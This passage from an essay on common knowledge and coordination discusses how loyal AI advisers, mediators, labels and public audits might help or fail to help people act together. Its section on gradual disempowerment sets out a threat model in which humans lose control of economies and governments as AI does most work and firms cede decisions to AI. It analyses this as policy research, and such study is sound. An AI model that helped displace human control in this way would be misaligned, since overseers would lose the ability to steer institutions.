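| The same for everyone | Nothing |
| The same for everyone | Everyone received the same answer |
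| Tailored to each resident | Only that answers are tailored |
| Tailored to each resident | 90% of answers mention the flood risk |

In both tailored conditions, the researchers would leave the flood risk out of a randomly chosen tenth of the answers. Each resident would guess how many others had been told about the risk, then decide whether to join a project with a randomly chosen partner from the same condition. If the risk was serious, partners who both joined would gain £1 each, and anyone who joined alone would lose £2 from her participation fee. If the risk was minor, anyone who joined would lose £2. Each resident would therefore want to know whether her partner had heard about the risk.

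The researchers would compare only residents who had been told that the risk was serious. Since all of them would know about the risk, any increase in joining when they learned that everyone had the same answer would come from what they knew about one another. The tailored conditions would show whether publishing the 90% figure was enough to get people to join even when their answers were not identical. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who join, the researchers would need about 1,650 people, only slightly more than took part in Renault and colleagues' survey experiment.

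The guesses would also show which mistake people tend to make. Residents who underestimated how many others had been told would miss chances to cooperate, as the households in the silent town did. Those who assumed that everyone had read the same answer might join too readily, as many bakers did after a messenger told them the butcher knew the price.

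## Whether a loyal AI adviser for everyone would be enough

Better advice may not be enough for people who misjudge what their neighbours know. Suppose each household in the silent town had an AI adviser that knew all the facts about the water, never flattered anyone and worked only for that household. Ruth's adviser would tell her that the water is unsafe, and that signing the demand makes sense only if it has a better than two-thirds chance of success. If the adviser knew nothing about her neighbours' intentions, it would tell her to stay at home. The other 999 households would get the same accurate and loyal advice, so nobody would repair the water main.

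### Keeping a share of influence

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) gave a reason to expect more from loyal advisers. He considered people competing with AI systems that do not share their goals. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use an equivalent one to gain about as much influence. The influence has to be flexible, like money, so that people can decide later how to use it. If the assumption holds, people with good enough AI systems of their own can keep their share of influence without first working out what future they want.

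Christiano treats this as a premise for other arguments, not as an established fact. In the comments on his post, the researcher Wei Dai objected that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that understands her goals and pursues them directly. Christiano replied that the AI should serve the preferences its user would have on reflection, including her wish to stay in control. An adviser loyal in this sense would question a bad plan instead of just carrying it out.

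Wei Dai also pointed out that people use the phrase for two different claims: that a group can keep its share of influence, and that keeping it leads to an acceptable outcome. In the silent town, only the first is true. Each household keeps exactly one-thousandth of the town's influence by staying at home, and none could do better by copying a neighbour, because the neighbours are at home too.

Copying may not even preserve a group's share when everyone faces a common danger. Suppose a large group owns 600 of a society's 1,000 units of wealth, and 20 small groups own 20 each. There is a 20% chance of a disaster that would destroy everything. Twenty safeguards are available, each costing 5 units and lowering that chance by one percentage point. The first safeguard is worth about 6 units to the large group and the last is worth slightly more than 5, but each is worth only 0.2 to a small group.

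The large group therefore buys all 20 safeguards, and its wealth falls to 500 out of a total of 900. Everyone is safer, but the large group's share has dropped from 60% to 56% because the small groups paid nothing. It can't copy their strategy, because if it stopped paying, nobody would buy the safeguards. This is what Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small, and better advice to each group would not prevent it.

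### What a warning can and cannot change

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of economies, cultures and governments without any AI system seizing power. These institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions need human work. About 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labour. If AI did most of the work, a government could live off taxes on AI profits and would have less reason to look after its citizens. Companies that kept people in charge of decisions could lose to faster rivals that did not, and the winners could use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

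Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making individual AI systems do what their designers intend would not be enough to stop this process. They also doubt that people would coordinate to stop it, because the same changes could give governments much more influence over what citizens think and do.

Critics reply that people with wise, loyal advisers would see most of these problems coming. A shareholder could ask whether a new way of running her company would make her lose control, and vote against it if so. She would have a selfish reason to do this and would not need to coordinate with anyone. People would also still own the machines and collect the income from them, unless they gave the machines away. On this view, the greater dangers are AI systems that do not do what people want, and a few people ending up with most of the power. But some of these critics accept that problems requiring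 coordination may be different.

A loyal adviser's warning may change nobody's decision. Suppose two rival companies can each keep people in charge or hand their decisions to AI. If both keep people in charge, each earns 10, and if both hand over, each earns 6. A company that hands over alone earns 12 and leaves its rival with 3. Whatever its rival does, each company earns more by handing over, so a loyal adviser would recommend it to both, while warning that they would end up worse off than if both had kept people in charge. Making the warning public would not help, because each company is already sure what the other will do.

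Advice about the other company becomes useful if the earnings are different. Suppose handing over alone earns only 9, because customers dislike companies that do it. Each company then does best to match the other, so they have a coordination problem like Ruth and Omar's. Each should keep people in charge if it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that its rival will do the same.

Even with the original earnings, the companies could cooperate if they expected to keep competing. Suppose each would hand over permanently once the other did. A company that handed over first would gain 2 in the first year and lose 4 in every later year, so cooperation would be worthwhile if the chance of each further year of competition was above one-third. This supports the critics' view in cases where a few governments or companies deal with one another repeatedly, but only if each can see what the others are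 doing.

### Whether cooperation gets easier as everyone gets smarter

A central question in the dispute is whether collective action becomes easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together. If two countries in an arms race each sent an AI diplomat, the diplomats might find a treaty that human negotiators would have missed. But each might race to commit its own country to a position that the other would have to accept. A country with a weaker diplomat might also reject a fair but complicated treaty for fear of a trap. One of the paper's authors has admitted being unsure of the answer.

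Better reasoning can make coordination harder. An adviser that explained the logic of Rubinstein's e-mail game to Ruth and Omar might talk them out of complaining about their pipe. More accurate private estimates would not necessarily help a crowd either, because in the global game they do not change which moves succeed.

The guessing game is more encouraging. If it were common knowledge that all the players had equally good advisers, each could predict the others' choices, and nobody would lose by reasoning further than the rest. Knowing that the others have good advisers can therefore be as important to a player as having one.

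Forecasting tools raise a further difficulty, because in the silent town a forecast can make itself come true. *Design sketches* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes tools that people could query like a search engine to get a probability as good as a top human forecaster's. If every household received a forecast that the demand had a 10% chance of success, nobody would sign and the demand would fail. If they all received a forecast of 95% and trusted it, everyone would sign and the demand would succeed. The town's conditions are otherwise the same in both cases, so the tool's designers would have to decide which forecast to give. A careful household would also want to know whether its neighbours had received the same forecast.

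### Groups that last

Some political scientists think that people who focus on how well individuals reason misunderstand democracy. In their view, citizens learn what they want, and whom they can rely on, through years in unions, parties, churches and campaigns, rather than by working out their interests alone and then adding up the results. The philosopher John Dewey similarly held that a public forms when people who share a problem recognise it and act together.

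ISAIAH is a Minnesota coalition of churches, Muslim organisations, about 500 child-care centres and other groups. In 2022, while the coalition was preparing a campaign for new welfare laws, the US Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion. Many of the coalition's progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim members and some others supported the decision. Doran Schrantz, its director at the time, has described how it stayed together through difficult discussions, after years of regular meetings in which its organisers had practised settling their differences. The following year, it helped to win the new laws, although its allies had a majority of only one in the state senate.

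A personal adviser could have accurately told each member how many of her allies disagreed with her about abortion, but it could not have replaced the years of shared work that led her to expect them to turn up anyway. Such groups also lead people to expect future dealings with each other, an expectation the two rival companies needed. By contrast, a campaign that uses AI to send each voter a different appeal may win her vote without giving her any ties to its other supporters.

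This is one successful coalition, described by its own director. Its members might have stayed together for the sake of the welfare laws without so many meetings. Lasting groups can also do great harm, as when civic associations in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis gain power.

### Showing people what others think

AI could also help people learn about one another. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) includes tools for shared knowledge and coordination as well as tools for personal decisions. The proposals below differ in the kind of knowledge they could create and in whom people would have to trust.

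| Proposal | Knowledge it could create | Whom people must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Labels showing which communities accept a post | Nearly common knowledge if almost everyone sees the same label and knows this | The platform that identifies the communities |
| A summary of a group's views, sent to every member | Nearly common knowledge if members expect one another to read it | The system that interviews them |
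| Promises that take effect only if enough others join | None beforehand, but common knowledge of who joined if the list is announced | The mediator that holds the promises |
| A published record of what assistants told people | Mutual knowledge if everyone reads it alone, and common knowledge if someone announces it publicly | The AI companies and whoever checks their data |

Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues propose the labels in *Prosocial Media* (2025). They observe that social media algorithms choose posts for users by guessing which communities they belong to, but users do not see who else has read or agreed with those posts. A user can therefore mistake a small community's view for a general consensus. A label would show which community a post unites across its internal divisions, or which community's differences it represents fairly. Weyl and colleagues base their account on Lewis's and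 Aumann's idea of common knowledge, and accept common *p*-belief as a practical substitute.

The number of people who see a label matters as much as what is on it. Suppose a label shows that 80% of residents accept a post about Ruth and Omar's broken pipe. If 90% of residents see the label, and everyone knows this, Ruth can estimate a 72% chance (0.9 × 0.8) that Omar has seen it and accepts the post, which is high enough for her to complain. If only 70% see it, the chance is 56%, and she should keep quiet. They must also see the same label. If Ruth saw what shopkeepers thought and Omar saw what pensioners thought, each would learn something about the town, but neither would know what the other had read.

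Weyl and colleagues acknowledge that higher-order beliefs are hard to describe and even harder to get people to report. Platforms would have to infer communities from memberships, likes and similar data. *Finding Common Ground* (Landry, 2026) provides some evidence that memberships are informative, using "starter packs", lists of accounts that users of the social network Bluesky recommend to others. Two people's common ground depended more on how many communities with different topics they shared than on the total number they shared. Shared membership also added to common ground independently of how close the two people were in the network of who follows whom. But Ruth could not learn what Omar thinks about the pipe from the fact that they share a gardening group and a football group.

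Some people try to prevent others from learning what the public thinks. According to the Columbia Data Science Institute, Weyl cites research on China's "50 Cent Army", which floods social platforms with distracting and divisive posts to stop people from forming a shared understanding. A loyal adviser could filter out these posts for Ruth, but she still would not know whether they had influenced Omar.

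Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes extending X's Community Notes to the whole internet, with AI writing the notes. A note seen by every reader could work like a small announcement. It would also be cheap, because thousands of readers would share the cost, which Forethought estimates at 1 to 10 cents for a tweet-length post. Checking everything one person reads for misleading rhetoric could cost at least a dollar an hour, and possibly hundreds. Cost is therefore a reason to give everyone the same note instead of a personal one.

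Another of Forethought's tools would rate public figures on whether their past claims were true and whether they kept their promises. On controversial subjects, it might let users choose which sources to trust. That could make people more willing to use it, but Ruth and Omar could then see different ratings for the same councillor. Forethought also expects unreliable figures to attack the ratings and perhaps create rival tools. If they succeeded, even a resident who trusted a rating could not assume that her neighbours trusted it too.

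Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a system for smaller groups. An AI mediator would interview 3 to 300 people separately, send them all a summary of where they agree and disagree, and revise its proposals in response to their comments. The private interviews would let people express opinions they might hide in front of their neighbours. The shared summary would tell everyone what the group thinks, and everyone would know that the others had been told the same. A participant could still lie to the mediator or try to manipulate it, so the others would need a way to check for this.

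### Promises that depend on other people's promises

AI delegates could also help people act together without knowing much about one another. In the silent town, each household's delegate could promise a neutral mediator that the household would sign. The mediator would keep these promises secret until enough people had made them, as Callisto does with the reports it stores.

The households would have to trust the mediator to count correctly and keep failed promises secret. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 30% chance that enough households will join. With the same payoffs as before, she should promise her signature if she thinks the chance of a leak after a failure is below about 21%. At that threshold, her expected gain from a successful demand (0.3 × 1) roughly equals her expected loss from a leak (0.7 × 0.21 × 2). A leak risk below 21% is a much easier condition to meet than a two-thirds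 chance of success, but a mediator with a reputation for gossip would deter her.

Enforceable promises can also help when knowledge about others is not enough. Suppose each of the rival companies deposits 4 with an arbiter and loses it if it hands its decisions to AI. A company that handed over alone would then get 8, compared with 10 if it kept people in charge. If its rival handed over too, it would get 2 by handing over and 3 by keeping people in charge. Each company would therefore do better to keep people in charge whatever its rival did. A company would agree to the deposit only if the other made one too.

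The arbiter would have to find out whether either company had broken the agreement. Forethought suggests an AI auditor that would inspect one party's confidential records, answer questions agreed in advance and then delete the data. But it says today's systems are not secure enough for high-stakes negotiations and have not been shown to be neutral enough for full-scale arbitration. ARIA, a British research funding agency, plans to support work on secure coordination between AI agents and to offer prizes for the best tools.

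Even a secure mediator could not guarantee an agreement. Forethought notes that people can sometimes gain by misreporting what they want, and that no mediator can prevent this entirely without giving up many good deals. Conditional promises can also be threats. Suppose Ruth's street commits to supporting a flood wall only if Omar's street pays for it, and Omar's street commits to supporting it only if Ruth's street pays. The town will then get no wall. Faster delegates might help both streets avoid this, or might just help each street try to make its threat first.

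### A public record of private answers

Whether Ruth campaigned for the flood wall depended on whether other residents' assistants had told them about the flood risk. An independent body could check the companies' records and publish only an overall figure, for example that 90% of residents had received an answer that mentioned the risk. Forethought describes similar checks for public institutions, in which AI would compare an institution's confidential records with its public claims and report discrepancies without revealing the records.

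The body would have to announce the figure publicly, for example on the evening news, so that residents could expect their neighbours to have heard it. Residents would still have to trust the AI companies not to alter or leave out records. Forethought acknowledges that checking becomes much harder when an institution is trying to deceive the checker.

Public tests would not require access to anyone's conversations. Forethought suggests asking AI systems the same question with the user's implied views reversed, and publishing how much the answers change. If they changed little, residents would have more reason to expect that people with different politics had received similar answers. But Forethought expects few people to look up the results themselves, so journalists and other trusted people would have to pass them on.

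Tools like these would also help people who want to coordinate against the public. Forethought warns of price-fixing, crime rings and coups, especially when the tools keep communication confidential. It still expects some versions to do more good than harm, but considers the question open.

Who gets the tools first could therefore matter a lot. In Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*, which Weyl and colleagues cite as a warning, the poor receive personalised news while the powerful all read the same newspaper, which gives them a shared culture that helps them rule. Forethought also worries that expensive coordination tools would reach wealthy people before the public. Three landlords with good delegates could quickly agree to raise rents together, while their 1,000 tenants, each with a loyal adviser but no trusted mediator, might never organise a response.
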